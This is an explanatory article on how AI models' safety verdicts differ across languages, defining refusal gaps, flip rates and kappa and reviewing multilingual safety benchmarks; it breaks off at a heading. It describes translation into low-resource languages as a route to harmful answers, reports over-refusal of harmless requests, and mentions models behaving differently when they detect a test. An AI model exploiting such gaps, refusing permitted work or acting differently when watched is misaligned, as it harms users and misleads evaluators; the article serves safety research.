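# Do AI systems give the same safety verdict in every language?

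## What it means for two languages to get the same verdict

A large language model is a program that has learned, from a very large body of text, to continue any text it receives. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models, and their developers train them to refuse some requests. A model's *safety verdict* is whether it answers a sensitive request, answers part of it, or refuses. Most of these models accept requests in dozens of languages, and researchers have reported for some years that the verdict on the same request can change with the language.

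A harmless request can sound dangerous. Someone whose computer has frozen might ask, "How do I kill a process that has stopped responding?" Programmers say "kill" to mean ending a running program. A word-for-word Swahili version would be roughly *Ninawezaje kuua mchakato uliokwama?*, where *kuua* is the ordinary verb for killing a person or an animal.

A model might give the right command for killing a process in both English and Swahili. It might answer in English but refuse in Swahili because its training text has many English questions about killing processes and few Swahili ones. Or it might refuse in English and answer in Swahili, because its developers taught it to refuse mostly through English examples, and the English word "kill" triggers a refusal that *kuua* doesn't. The Swahili reply might also give half the answer with many warnings, or misunderstand the question and describe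 an industrial process.

Refusal rates differ between languages in both directions. *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) compared English and Swahili and found that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 refused 169 neutral sentence-completion prompts in English and none in Swahili. Of the 169, 104 concerned race or ethnicity. Google's Gemini refused none in either language. *HealMed* (2026), which used medical questions in nine languages, found the reverse pattern for the older GPT-4o, which refused about 16 of 3,600 questions, 14 of them in Swahili or Zulu. HealMed's counts are tiny, and the two studies used different models and prompts, so one result doesn't cancel the other. Together they show that models don't consistently refuse more, or less, in Swahili.

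### Where a refusal comes from

Developers first train a model on general text, which *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2025) describes as running to trillions of tokens (words and pieces of words). They then tune the model on particular tasks and on examples of replies that people prefer. Safety training is part of this later stage. People or other models mark which replies are acceptable, and the model learns which requests to refuse and how.

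General training and safety training draw on different mixes of languages. Mustafa and Wu (2026), in *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World*, reviewed 37 benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions with a scoring rule). They point out that a model learns its many languages in general training, while the data for safety training remain largely English. A model may therefore write passable Swahili but have seen few examples of refusals in it. Developers' reports suggest that few of them close this gap. Yong, Ermis and colleagues (2025), in *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research*, looked at the top-ranked models on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on users' votes. Among 24 models with a published system report, 20 had wide multilingual support, but only 5 had reports describing safety training and adversarial testing in several languages.

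Some services add a filter, a separate model that reads the request or the reply and blocks it if it looks harmful. Filters can also perform unevenly across languages. Mustafa and Wu cite a test from Singapore in which WildGuard, an openly available filter, had an F1 score of 78.89% on Singlish and 2.32% on Tamil. F1 combines the share of harmful texts a filter catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. Mustafa and Wu also cite filters that block statistically unusual text, on the assumption that attacks look unusual. These filters blocked 87.1% of harmless Bengali questions, because all Bengali text looks unusual to a system with little Bengali data.

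A request blocked by a filter and one refused by the model look much the same to the user. A test that goes through a company's service measures the model and any filter together, while a test that runs a downloaded model measures only the model. The two tests can produce different results for the same language without either being wrong.

Researchers call a language *low-resource* when it has little digital text and few datasets to train on. The number of speakers has little to do with it. Bengali, for example, usually counts as low-resource despite having about 230 million native speakers. Mustafa and Wu distinguish three shortages that the term covers: training text, tests in the language, and the institutions and trained annotators who could make such tests. A language can have a worse shortage of one than of another. Bengali now has several safety tests that Bengali speakers helped to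 write. The languages of Central Asia and much of sub-Saharan Africa, and the Indigenous languages of the Americas, have almost none, so nobody knows much about the verdicts AI systems give in them.

### Two errors, and a reply that is neither

A model's safety verdict can be wrong in two ways. *Under-refusal* is answering a request the model should have refused. Cui and colleagues, in line with several large developers, define *over-refusal* as refusing to give a helpful response when a safe and plausible one is possible. Over-refusal occurs mostly on *borderline requests*, those near the line between what a model should answer and what it should refuse. Questions picked at random from ordinary datasets hardly ever trigger it.

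Researchers therefore have to write borderline requests on purpose. XSTest, an early English set, has 250 safe prompts written by hand to look alarming. Cui and colleagues automated the job and produced 80,000 prompts. They had one model write harmful requests and rewrite each into five harmless ones that would still sound suspicious, then kept those that at least two of three other models judged safe. Across 32 models, those that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89 (1 would mean the two orderings match exactly).

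The correlation matters for comparing languages, because a lower refusal rate in Swahili can mean that the model refuses fewer harmless requests or that it answers more harmful ones. These two errors don't have to rise or fall together from one language to the next. In LinguaSafe, one of the benchmarks that Mustafa and Wu review, Claude produced fewer harmful replies in Arabic and Thai than in English but refused more harmless requests.

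A reply can also be *off-target*, neither refusing nor answering, because the model has misread the question, switched language or written something incoherent. *SomaliBench Eval* (Dahir, 2026) tested four small open models on 100 harmful requests in English and Somali and sorted the replies into refused, complied and unclear. Aya-23-8B, a multilingual model from Cohere, refused 83 requests in English and only 5 in Somali, but it also complied less often in Somali, with 4 requests against 17 in English. The other 91 Somali replies were unclear. Aya also refused 34% of 50 harmless Somali prompts and gave a helpful reply to 2%. This is an extreme case, since Aya's developers do not list Somali as a supported language. Still, any study that sorts replies into "refused" and "everything else" would group most of Aya's Somali replies with successful answers to harmful requests.

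### What counts as the same request

Researchers call versions of the same request in several languages *parallel*. "The same" can mean at least three things, and the choice among them affects the result for borderline requests.

Literal translation is the cheapest way to make a multilingual safety test, since a machine can translate an English test set into ten languages in an afternoon. Mustafa and Wu report that translation from English is still the most common method, but the quality varies widely. LinguaSafe's translation error rate was 71% in Bengali and 36% in Malay before a language model rewrote the translations and people corrected them, which lowered the rates to 12% and 3%. When ChatGPT was used to translate SafetyBench, a Chinese and English test, it declined some unsafe items and altered others.

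A correct literal translation can still make a request more or less likely to be judged unsafe. *Kuua mchakato*, the literal Swahili for "kill a process", keeps the alarming verb but loses the programmers' idiom that makes the English harmless. A Swahili speaker with a frozen computer might instead ask how to close (*kufunga*) the program, which doesn't sound alarming.

Having native speakers write or check the translations addresses part of this problem. For *IndicSafe*, Pattnayak and Chowdhuri (2026) wrote 500 prompts in English and had native speakers translate them into 12 South Asian languages, with instructions to preserve intent, tone and the framing of the harm rather than the exact words. Bilingual reviewers then checked 720 of the translations and replaced 28. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) measures how much helpfulness models lose to safety training in different languages.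 Native speakers rated each language's prompts for naturalness and fidelity, and the researchers also ran automatic quality scores. On one such score, the best and worst languages differed by only about 0.06. The differences between languages in the main result were far larger, and the researchers concluded that poor translation was an implausible explanation for those differences.

That reasoning is sound for most prompts but weaker for borderline ones, because a quality score shows whether the meaning survived, not whether the translated request is as borderline as the original. No Swahili version of the frozen computer request can keep both the alarming verb and the natural phrasing. If the test uses *kuua* ("kill"), a refusal may come from a phrasing that few Swahili speakers would use. If it uses *kufunga* ("close"), the request is less alarming than the English one and should be easier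 for the model to judge. The natural phrasing is better for testing how the model treats Swahili speakers, while the literal one is useful for testing whether refusal follows meaning or surface words.

In the third sense, the request is also adapted to the local setting. A Kenyan version might replace the frozen computer with a frozen mobile-money app. This changes language and content together, so a difference in verdict could come from either. *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026), a test about national security and public safety in Korea, separates the two by using four versions of each request: the original English, a Korean translation, and English and Korean versions adapted to the Korean setting. Comparing the two English versions isolates the effect of the setting, and comparing each English version with its Korean counterpart isolates the effect of the language.

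Some local harms have no English counterpart. IndoSafety, an Indonesian benchmark, includes categories such as misinterpretations of Pancasila, the country's founding philosophy. The same word can also be harmless in one place and offensive in another. Yong and colleagues give the example of "banana", which in South-East Asia can be a slur against people of Asian descent who are seen as having adopted Western values. In such cases, a model may be right to refuse a request in one place and answer it in another.

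### Refusal gaps and flips

Suppose the requests really are parallel. The usual next step is to compare refusal rates. If a model refuses a share $R_{en}$ of the requests in English and a share $R_{\ell}$ in another language, the *refusal gap* is

$$G = R_{en} - R_{\ell}.$$

Dahir uses this measure. A positive gap means the model refuses more often in English. When the requests are harmful, this is a failure of protection in the other language, and when they are harmless, English speakers get worse service.

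The gap compares two totals and ignores which requests make them up. Suppose a model gets the same 100 borderline requests in English and in Swahili. It refuses 20 in each language, but only 8 requests are refused in both. The gap is zero, even though 24 requests got different verdicts.

| Invented example | Swahili: refuses | Swahili: answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| English: refuses | 8 | 12 | 20 |
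| English: answers | 12 | 68 | 80 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

The refusal gap is 0. Yet 24 of the 100 requests get a different verdict when the language changes. Each of these is a *flip*. Write $b$ for the requests that the model refuses only in English, $c$ for those that it refuses only in the other language, and $n$ for all requests. Then

$$G = \frac{b-c}{n}, \qquad F = \frac{b+c}{n},$$

where $F$ is the *flip rate*. The gap subtracts what the flip rate adds, so flips in opposite directions cancel in the one and pile up in the other. The flip rate can never be smaller than the size of the gap.

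On plainly harmful requests, the gap and the flip rate tend to be close. Dahir reports $b$ and $c$ for each model. For Aya they are 82 and 4, giving a gap of 78 points and a flip rate of 86%. Almost all the flips go in the same direction because the model refuses nearly everything in English. On borderline requests, the two measures may not be close. A model can wrongly refuse questions about one topic in English and a different topic in Swahili, at the same rate in both languages.

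McNemar's test, the standard significance test for paired yes-or-no data, doesn't help here because it compares $b$ with $c$, so it tests only the gap. With 12 on each side, it detects no difference. Something similar happened outside safety research. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) asked eight models how they would vote on the same political questions in German, French, Italian and Romansh. Cohere's Command A gave the same answer in all four languages on 77.1% of the votes, so its answer varied with the language on more than a fifth of them. McNemar tests still found no significant language effect for it. They found one only for Llama and Mistral, the two least consistent models. The small set of votes also limited the tests' power, but more votes would not have helped them detect flips that balance out.

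Raw agreement in the invented example is 76%, which sounds respectable until one asks how much agreement would arise by luck. If the model refused a random 20 requests in each language, both would refuse together $0.2 \times 0.2 = 4\%$ of the time and both would answer $0.8 \times 0.8 = 64\%$ of the time. That is 68% agreement from two sets of verdicts with no connection at all. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this. With $P_o$ for the observed agreement and $P_e$ for the agreement expected by chance,

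$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e} = \frac{0.76 - 0.68}{1 - 0.68} = 0.25.$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. At 0.25, knowing the English verdict helps rather little in predicting the Swahili one. Since $P_o = 1 - F$, kappa can also be written as $\kappa = 1 - F/(1 - P_e)$, so once you know the refusal rates, you can calculate either the flip rate or kappa from the other.

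The correction matters most when a model rarely refuses, as is often the case with newer models. Suppose a model refuses 2 of 100 requests in each language but never refuses the same request in both. Agreement is 96%, and kappa is about −0.02. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports the same contrast for *judge models*, the separate models that researchers use to label replies as safe, unsafe or refused. When the researchers reworded a reply without changing its meaning, the judges' safety labels overlapped almost completely, but chance-corrected agreement was substantially lower.

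If a model refuses every request in English, kappa is 0 whether the model refuses 5% or 95% of them in the other language, because observed and expected agreement are equal. Kappa is therefore a poor measure for plainly harmful requests but a good one for borderline requests, where both verdicts occur often enough to compare.

### Flips that have nothing to do with language

A model can give different verdicts on the same request even in one language. It usually picks each word at random, favoring the more likely ones, and a setting called *temperature* controls how much its choices vary. At temperature zero it always picks the most likely word, though tiny rounding differences in the hardware can still change the outcome. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave 876 harmful requests to four small open models five times at each temperature. Depending on the model, between 5% and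 12% of the requests got more than one verdict at temperature zero, and between 12% and 24% did at temperature one, so a single reply per request is not a reliable measure of a model's verdict.

The flip rate between reruns of the same prompt in the same language sets a *noise floor*, and only flips above it can count as an effect of language. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, give the subtraction a name in a neighbouring problem. They reworded the written safety policy that a judge model applies, without changing its meaning, and defined the *excess flip rate* as the flip rate after rewording minus the flip rate when they reran the identical prompt. Replace "reworded" with "translated" and the measure fits languages:

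$$F_{excess} = F_{en,sw} - F_{en,en}.$$

In the invented example, suppose that 10 of the 100 verdicts flip when someone reruns the English requests. That leaves about 14 of the 24 flips for language to explain. The 14 is only an estimate of the total. To tell whether language or chance flipped the verdict on a particular request, someone would have to run that request many times in both languages.

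The word "about" hides an assumption that a little algebra brings out. Say that the model refuses a given request with probability $p$ in English and $q$ in Swahili. Two English runs disagree with probability $2p(1-p)$, and two Swahili runs with probability $2q(1-q)$. One run of each disagrees with probability $p(1-q) + q(1-p)$. Subtract the average of the first two from the third, and everything cancels except

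$$(p-q)^2.$$

This is the right quantity to measure because it is zero only when the model is equally likely to refuse the request in both languages, and it grows as the two probabilities move apart. Calculating it requires the noise floor of both languages. If Swahili verdicts are noisier, which seems likely for a language the model handles less well, an English-only floor is too low. Suppose 20 verdicts flip when the Swahili requests are run twice. The proper floor, the average of the two languages' floors, is then 15, which leaves only 9 flips to attribute to language.

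The floor and the flip rate also have to come from comparing the same number of runs. Larsen counted a request as flipping if any of its five runs differed, which catches far more flips than comparing two runs. If a model refuses a request one time in ten, two runs will differ 18% of the time and five runs will differ 41% of the time. Subtracting a five-run floor from a two-run flip rate would therefore hide real language effects. Weng and colleagues avoid the problem by running each prompt three times and counting disagreements pair by pair.

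High temperature can also hide a language effect. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2026) studied agents, models that carry out tasks with software tools, and compared how consistently a model acted within one language with how well its actions agreed across languages. The gap between the two was 0.086 with ordinary sampling and 0.207 with sampling switched off. It grew because the model became more consistent within each language, while agreement across languages hardly changed. The paper acknowledges that part of this increase is automatic, since a model without sampling nearly always repeats itself. The study also measured agents' choices of action rather than refusals. Even so, the result is evidence against the common suspicion that differences between languages are mostly sampling noise.

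### More than two languages

There are two natural ways to measure agreement across several languages, and they give very different numbers. *Mitigating Cross-Lingual Cultural Inconsistencies in LLMs via Consensus-Driven Preference Optimisation* (2026), a study of answers to cultural questions, has formulas for both. *Soft consistency* is the share of language pairs that match, averaged over all requests. *Hard consistency* is the share of requests on which every language gives the same answer. Hard consistency falls as languages are added, even if no language gets worse.

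The best-known item-by-item result for refusals and safety labels comes from Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, who ran their 12-language set through ten models and had GPT-4o label each of the 60,000 replies as safe, unsafe, refusal or ambiguous. Only 12.8% of prompts got the same label in all twelve languages, and they conclude that switching language changes the verdict almost nine times in ten. But their consistency scores for individual models range from 58.0% for Mistral 7B to 84.8% for xAI's Grok-3. Since 12.8% is below the lowest of these scores, it can't be their average, so the scores must measure something different, presumably a less strict kind of agreement. The figures are compatible. If each verdict independently matched a prompt's usual verdict 85% of the time, all twelve would match on about 14% of prompts. Someone who switches from Hindi to Odia will see the verdict change much less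 often than nine times in ten.

Two features of the study raise the flip count further. First, it took one reply per prompt, at a temperature above zero, and did not measure how much the labels vary by chance. Second, the labels overlap. The guidelines for the human annotators, which mirrored GPT-4o's instructions, put a clear and appropriate refusal under both "safe" and "refusal", so the same refusal in Hindi and Odia could count as a disagreement. These problems don't undermine the ranking of the models, since all ten went through the same procedure. The study's entropy score, which is 0 when all languages get the same label and 2 when the labels split evenly four ways, averages 0.51 for Grok-3 and 1.35 for Mistral 7B. Labelling noise alone is unlikely to produce a gap that wide.

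### How often researchers count flips

Two languages seldom get the same verdict, at least for refusals. Much of the reason is that safety research is mostly about English. Yong and colleagues collected nearly 300 papers published from 2020 to 2024 at the main language processing conferences and workshops, choosing those with "safe" or "safety" in the abstract. They reviewed the papers by hand and discarded the 28% that were about something else. English-only papers rose from 6 in 2020 to 118 in 2024, while papers covering other languages rose from 1 to 35, so the absolute gap widened. Chinese came second to English, with roughly a tenth of the papers. In about half of the English-only papers, the language studied was never named.

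Other languages also tend to appear "in herds", as Yong and colleagues put it, meaning that a paper tests many at once and examines none closely. Afrikaans appears in one paper in the collection, alongside about 30 other languages. The survey searched one family of venues by keyword, so it misses work from elsewhere, but these venues are where one would expect the most linguistic variety.

Papers that test many languages at once tend to report averages. Yong and colleagues went back to a published table of harmlessness scores in ten languages and added a column for each model's worst language. The open model Vicuna averaged 69.3 out of 100 but scored 18.4 in Bengali. ChatGPT had a higher average than Google's PaLM-2 (85.6 against 82.2) but a lower worst score (62.6 against 70.1), so which model looks safer depends on whether you compare averages or worst cases. Reporting every language separately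 would fix this problem, and Mustafa and Wu find that benchmarks do it fairly well. Of the nine features they score across 27 safety benchmarks, reporting by language does best, at 1.44 on a scale from 0 to 2. But separate reporting would do nothing about flips, and none of the nine features concerns agreement on individual requests. Only 5 of the 27 benchmarks measure over-refusal systematically, so most have no harmless requests on which the flips in the invented example could appear.

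The studies that do compare languages item by item mostly measure something related to refusal rather than refusal itself. *MrGuard* (2025) presents a filter and reports the share of parallel prompts that get the same safety label in English and in each of eight other languages. *Same Rule, Different Verdicts* (2026) defines a "language flip" in almost the sense used here, but for judge models that apply a rule in Korean and in English. In studies of refusals or harmful answers, the paired figures are often secondary. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) uses its paired comparison of English with other languages as a check on the main analysis. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) gives the same prompts to four models in six languages and labels every reply as refusal, compliance or unusable, but its main comparison is between prompts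 that announce a test and prompts that announce real use.

Anyone who has labelled the same requests in two languages can count the flips, $b$ and $c$, from those labels in a few minutes. Dahir's paper reports both counts in a single column of a table.

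## Parallel tests with clearly harmful requests

The simplest parallel test uses requests that a model should refuse in every language. A researcher translates a fixed set of them, perhaps 100 requests for help with fraud, malware or violence, then sends every version to the same model with the same settings and counts the refusals. The correct response is clear, and because most models refuse nearly all such requests in English, a lower refusal rate in another language is easy to see.

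Most of these test sets were first written in English, and translation errors can distort the results. A language model used as the translator may tone down a harmful request, and the tested model may then refuse it less often for a reason unrelated to its own safety training. Untranslated items can also make a model look more consistent than it is, because it gets the same English text twice. In *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation*, Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2026) translated seven English test sets into 11 languages and found that about 1.2% of the items they checked were still in English, although these had passed every format check.

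### The 2023 results

*Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduced MultiJail, a test set of 315 harmful English requests that native speakers translated into nine languages. *All Languages Matter* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2023) introduced XSafety, which has 2,800 prompts in each of ten languages, mostly taken from a Chinese benchmark. Both teams found that models of the time refused less reliably when a request was translated out of English.

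On MultiJail, the June 2023 version of ChatGPT gave unsafe replies to 0.63% of the English requests and to an average of 10.19% in the other languages. For GPT-4, the rates were 0.95% and 5.96%. On XSafety, the same version of ChatGPT had rates of 1.0% in English and 15.9% in the other languages. The two sets share three languages besides English. Of these three, ChatGPT did best in Chinese, worse in Arabic and far worse in Bengali on both sets, with unsafe reply rates in Bengali of 28.25% on MultiJail and 37.4% on XSafety. The teams used different prompts, translators and judge models, so the shared ordering is unlikely to be a coincidence.

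Deng and colleagues grouped the languages by their share of Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages. ChatGPT's unsafe rate was higher in the groups with smaller shares, but individual languages didn't always follow this pattern. Swahili, in the lowest-share group, had the same unsafe rate as Vietnamese in the highest-share group (7.94%), and less than half the rate of Thai in the middle group (18.10%).

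These are rates of harmful replies, and a reply that isn't harmful isn't necessarily a refusal. Some XSafety prompts, for example, are remarks from unhappy users that call for a kind answer. MultiJail has a separate label, "invalid", for incoherent or irrelevant replies. In Bengali, Llama 2 gave unsafe replies to only 1.27% of requests, about the same as in English, but 40.63% of its Bengali replies were invalid. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell how much of Llama 2's low unsafe rate comes from safety and how much from invalid replies.

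### English and Somali

Dahir's Somali test, SomaliBench, counts refusals directly. Its 100 harmful requests come equally from HarmBench and AdvBench, two widely used English sets, and cover seven categories, including privacy, hate speech and weapons of mass destruction. Dahir, a native speaker, verified the Somali versions. Four open models each received every request once in English and once in Somali, with random sampling switched off. An English instruction to be "helpful, harmless, and honest" came before every request. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then labelled each reply as refused, complied or unclear.

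| Model | Refused in English | Refused in Somali | Refusal gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% (96 to 100) | 7% (3 to 12) | 93 points (88 to 98) |
| Aya-23-8B | 83% (75 to 90) | 5% (1 to 10) | 78 points (68 to 87) |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 96% (92 to 99) | 25% (17 to 34) | 71 points (61 to 80) |
| Gemma-2-9B | 100% (96 to 100) | 60% (50 to 70) | 40 points (31 to 50) |

The brackets hold 95% confidence intervals. Dahir estimated them by drawing 10,000 random samples of 100 request pairs from the set, allowing repeats within each sample, and measuring how much the rates varied. In two cells, the model refused all 100 requests, so every sample would also give 100%. For those cells, Dahir used a standard formula, the Wilson interval.

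All four gaps are far too large to be chance. Even Gemma's is at least 31 points at the low end, while Larsen's reruns of harmful requests at temperature zero changed only 5% to 12% of verdicts. Almost all the differences were requests refused only in English. Gemma refused 40 requests only in English and none only in Somali, and Llama refused 93 only in English and none only in Somali. The gap appeared in every category, from 53 points for misinformation to 80 for privacy, but each category had only 10 to 20 requests, so the ranking of categories is unreliable.

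It's much less clear that the models became more dangerous in Somali. Of the 400 Somali replies, 273 were unclear, 97 were refusals and 30 complied. Among the clear replies, Qwen refused 86.2% of the time and Gemma 85.7%, which is below their English rates but still high. Aya refused in 5 of 9 clear replies and Llama in 7 of 19, but these samples are too small to support a rate.

Dahir read the 30 Somali replies labelled as complying and found that only nine were coherent passages of Somali, all from Gemma. The others included short assertions, technical text in a mixture of languages, and Somali too broken or repetitive to be of much use. Gemma therefore had the smallest refusal gap but was also the only model that gave coherent harmful answers in Somali. This makes sense if the other three models' main problem is poor Somali. As a model learns the language better, it will produce fewer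 unclear replies, and its safety will then depend on whether it replaces them with refusals or real answers.

A control test supports this reading. Dahir gave the same models 50 harmless Somali requests and labelled the replies by hand. Gemma stayed on topic in 62% of its replies and was helpful in 32%. Llama stayed on topic in 6% and Qwen in none, although most of what they wrote looked like Somali. Models that can't answer a harmless question in Somali are unlikely to refuse clearly in it.

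Dahir also considers whether the way models split text into tokens could explain the differences. The four models used between 2.20 and 2.51 tokens per Somali word, compared with about 1.09 per English word. Gemma splits Somali words the least and refused the most, which is consistent with this explanation. But Aya splits them second least and refused the least, so with only four models, the evidence for the explanation is weak.

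Other parts of the set-up may have widened the gap. HarmBench and AdvBench are public, so the models may have seen the English requests, or close paraphrases, during training. They almost certainly never saw the Somali ones. Dahir also ran compressed copies of three of the models, which store each learned number with less precision, and compression may harm the models' Somali more than their English. The English instruction may have had more effect on English requests. Dahir lists these as open problems and plans to rerun at least one model at full precision.

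Dahir checked 74 of Claude's labels and agreed with all of them, but warns against reading much into this because the replies were easy to sort and because one person translated the requests, checked the labels and labelled the 34 replies that Claude declined to judge. Agreement is likely to be worse elsewhere. *TukaBench* (2026), which covers English and seven African languages and also separates refusals from replies that missed the point, found that judge models agreed less with people in lower-resource languages and in those with non-Latin scripts. Those languages also had the most replies that missed the point.

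### Yoruba, Hausa, Igbo and Igala

Faruna (2026), in *LSR*, tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, a commercial model, in English and four West African languages. The model refused about 90% of the harmful requests in English, 55% in Yoruba, 50% in Igbo, 40% in Hausa and 35% in Igala, which has about two million speakers. Faruna takes this ordering as evidence that refusals weaken as a language's share of the training data falls.

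The test used only 14 requests per language, so each reply moves the refusal rate by 7 percentage points. The published rates work out to roughly 13 refusals in English, 8 in Yoruba, 7 in Igbo, 6 in Hausa and 5 in Igala. The 95% Wilson interval is 33% to 79% for Yoruba and 16% to 61% for Igala. Only three refusals separate these two languages, the highest and lowest of the four African languages, so the order of the four could be due to chance. The drop from English to Igala is harder to put down to chance, because the English interval starts at about 69%, above the top of Igala's.

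But the drop may not be due to language. The English requests are blunt, while those in the other four languages are indirect and have a local setting. Faruna wrote them this way to resemble what a native speaker might type, which is reasonable, but it means language and wording changed together. Faruna reports that Gemini also refused culturally framed requests at high rates in English, and concludes that language matters most, but gives no separate rates for those English requests. Testing English versions of all the indirect requests, and reporting their refusal rate separately, would have shown how much of the drop came from language.

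The counting method is also a problem. Faruna's program counted a reply as a refusal if it contained an English phrase such as "cannot assist" or had fewer than 20 words. A longer refusal written in Yoruba would count as an answer, which would widen the gap, and a short harmful reply would count as a refusal, which would narrow it. The program also had no label for off-target replies. Faruna argues that writing the requests natively, rather than translating them, guards against mistaking poor language ability for weak safety. It guards against bad translations, but a model could still read Igala badly.

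Faruna's summary measure, Refusal Centroid Drift, needs some care as well. The paper defines it as the share of English refusals lost in the other language,

$$RCD(\ell) = 1 - \frac{R_\ell}{R_{en}},$$

but the published values, from 0.35 for Yoruba to 0.55 for Igala, are simple differences between the two rates, in other words the refusal gap. The formula would give about 0.39 and 0.61. The name is also misleading, because it suggests a measurement of something inside the model, while Faruna calculated it from refusal rates alone.

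Faruna does document four cases, one in each West African language, in which Gemini gave harmful help that it did not give when asked in English. These cases show that such failures happen in a commercial model, but fourteen requests can't show how often they happen in Gemini 2.5 Flash, let alone in other models or later versions of Gemini.

### Larger and newer models

The four models Dahir tested date from 2024. They have 7 to 9 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns), far fewer than the models behind the leading chatbots. Dahir chose them partly because people run such models on their own computers and companies build cheap products on them, including for African and diaspora users. So the Somali results matter for those users but are weak evidence about the best current systems.

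The 2026 results for newer models are mixed. For *AfriGuard*, Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026) wrote prompts based on local situations in African countries, half of them harmless and half harmful, and had native speakers review the translations into ten languages. They gave models the prompts in these languages and in English. GPT-5.6 Sol then scored how well each reply handled the risk and how good its language was. Both scores run from 0 to 100 here.

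| Model | Risk handling, African languages | Risk handling, English | Language quality, African languages | Language quality, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 96.7 | 98.8 | 86.2 | 99.0 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 82.7 | 87.8 | 69.0 | 93.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 68.5 | 87.5 | 46.8 | 73.5 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 47.1 | 66.9 | 6.4 | 53.7 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 36.0 | 78.0 | 16.4 | 65.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.2 | 76.0 | 8.4 | 74.1 |

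The drop in risk handling is about 2 points for GPT-5.6 Luna, 5 for Gemini 3.6 Flash and 44 for Llama 3.1 8B, one of the models in Dahir's test. A model can lose points by answering a harmful request, refusing a harmless one or writing something incoherent, and the averages don't show which, so these drops don't measure refusals alone. The judge comes from the same developer as Luna, the top-scoring model. That may have raised Luna's absolute score, but it's less clear why it would shrink the difference between Luna's two scores. It seems that the best commercial models now handle risk in these languages nearly as well as in English, while small open models do much worse in these languages than in English.

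Azime and colleagues use the term *incidental non-assistance* for a reply that fails to help only because its language is poor or incomplete. They warn that such replies can make a model look safer than it is, but in Dahir's results they make a model look worse. The effect depends on what the researcher counts. An incoherent reply passes as safe in a study that counts harmful answers, as MultiJail does, but is a failure in one that counts refusals. Two studies of the same model could therefore get identical replies, and one could report no gap between languages while the other reports a very large one.

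*Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* tested ten models that can call an outside tool before they reply, across seven languages. Only 2.0% of the replies written without a tool call were harmful, but a low rate of harmful replies doesn't necessarily mean that the models refused. In the study's breakdown of replies from one small model, Qwen-2.5-3B, refusals made up 22.2% in Lao and 20.0% in Haitian Creole. Most of the rest were misunderstandings or replies that sidestepped the request because of its language.

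Larger open models also differ from one another. In the tool study, Qwen-3.5-27B gave no harmful replies without a tool call in any of the seven languages, while the slightly larger Gemma-4-31B gave them to between 1.7% and 24.5% of harmful requests, with the highest rate in Igbo. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) put 200 HarmBench requests to open models in 60 languages and found a gap between English and translated requests for some models and almost none for others. Olmo-3.1-32B gave no harmful answers in English but gave them to 13.7% of translated requests. Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-OSS-20B stayed below 1% in both cases, and Llama-3.3-70B did worst in English. GPT-OSS's low rate in African languages may be partly due to replies that make no sense, since its AfriGuard language score there was 6.4.

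So the gap persists in some 2026 models and has nearly disappeared in others, and neither size nor release date predicts which models still have it. Training is a plausible reason, but these tests can't confirm it because they compare finished models that differ in many ways at once.

### Models that refuse too much

On a test made only of harmful requests, a program that refused every message would get a perfect score, with a 100% refusal rate in every language and a refusal gap of zero. Real models don't go that far, but the test still favors models that refuse more, even if they also refuse harmless requests. Al Sahili and colleagues tested two older open models in their 11 languages and found that Llama-3.1-8B refused too few harmful requests outside English, while Qwen2.5-7B refused too many harmless ones in all 11. A harmful-only test would detect Llama's problem but not Qwen's.

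The simplest correction is to subtract the refusal rate on harmless requests from the rate on harmful ones:

$$D = R_{harmful} - R_{harmless}.$$

A program that refuses everything scores 0 on this measure, as does one that refuses nothing. A perfect model scores 1. Dahir's control test makes it possible to calculate this score for Somali.

| Model, in Somali | Refused, harmful requests | Refused, harmless requests | Difference $D$ |
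|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.60 | 0.04 | 0.56 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| Aya-23-8B | 0.05 | 0.34 | −0.29 |

Gemma is still well ahead, and Qwen loses two-thirds of its apparent advantage over Llama. Aya refused harmless Somali requests far more often than harmful ones. Part of that gap may come from the labelling. Dahir labelled the harmless replies by hand, while Claude labelled nearly all the harmful ones, and one may have counted a vague Somali reply as a refusal where the other would have called it unclear. The harmless requests were also not matched to the harmful ones in topic or wording. Still, Aya's 5% refusal rate on harmful requests was already poor, and given how often it refused harmless ones, even those few refusals probably had little to do with harm.

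## Separating the effect of language from the prompt, the model and the translation

A model's raw failure rate, the share of its replies that a judge marks as unsafe, combines failures with different causes. Suppose a model gives unsafe replies to 5% of a set of harmful requests in English and 12% in Swahili. Its safety training may work less well in Swahili, but the translator may also have softened some requests, and others may mention American institutions that mean little in a Swahili conversation. Overall scores are hard to interpret even within one language. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, by Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues and published by the UK AI Security Institute, points out that safety benchmarks duplicate one another and that models may behave differently when they detect a test.

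Item response theory is a set of statistical methods from educational testing that estimate a student's ability and each question's difficulty at the same time. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) uses it to separate out the effect of language. The paper treats a language model as the student, a harmful prompt as the question, and a safe reply as a correct answer.

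### The equation

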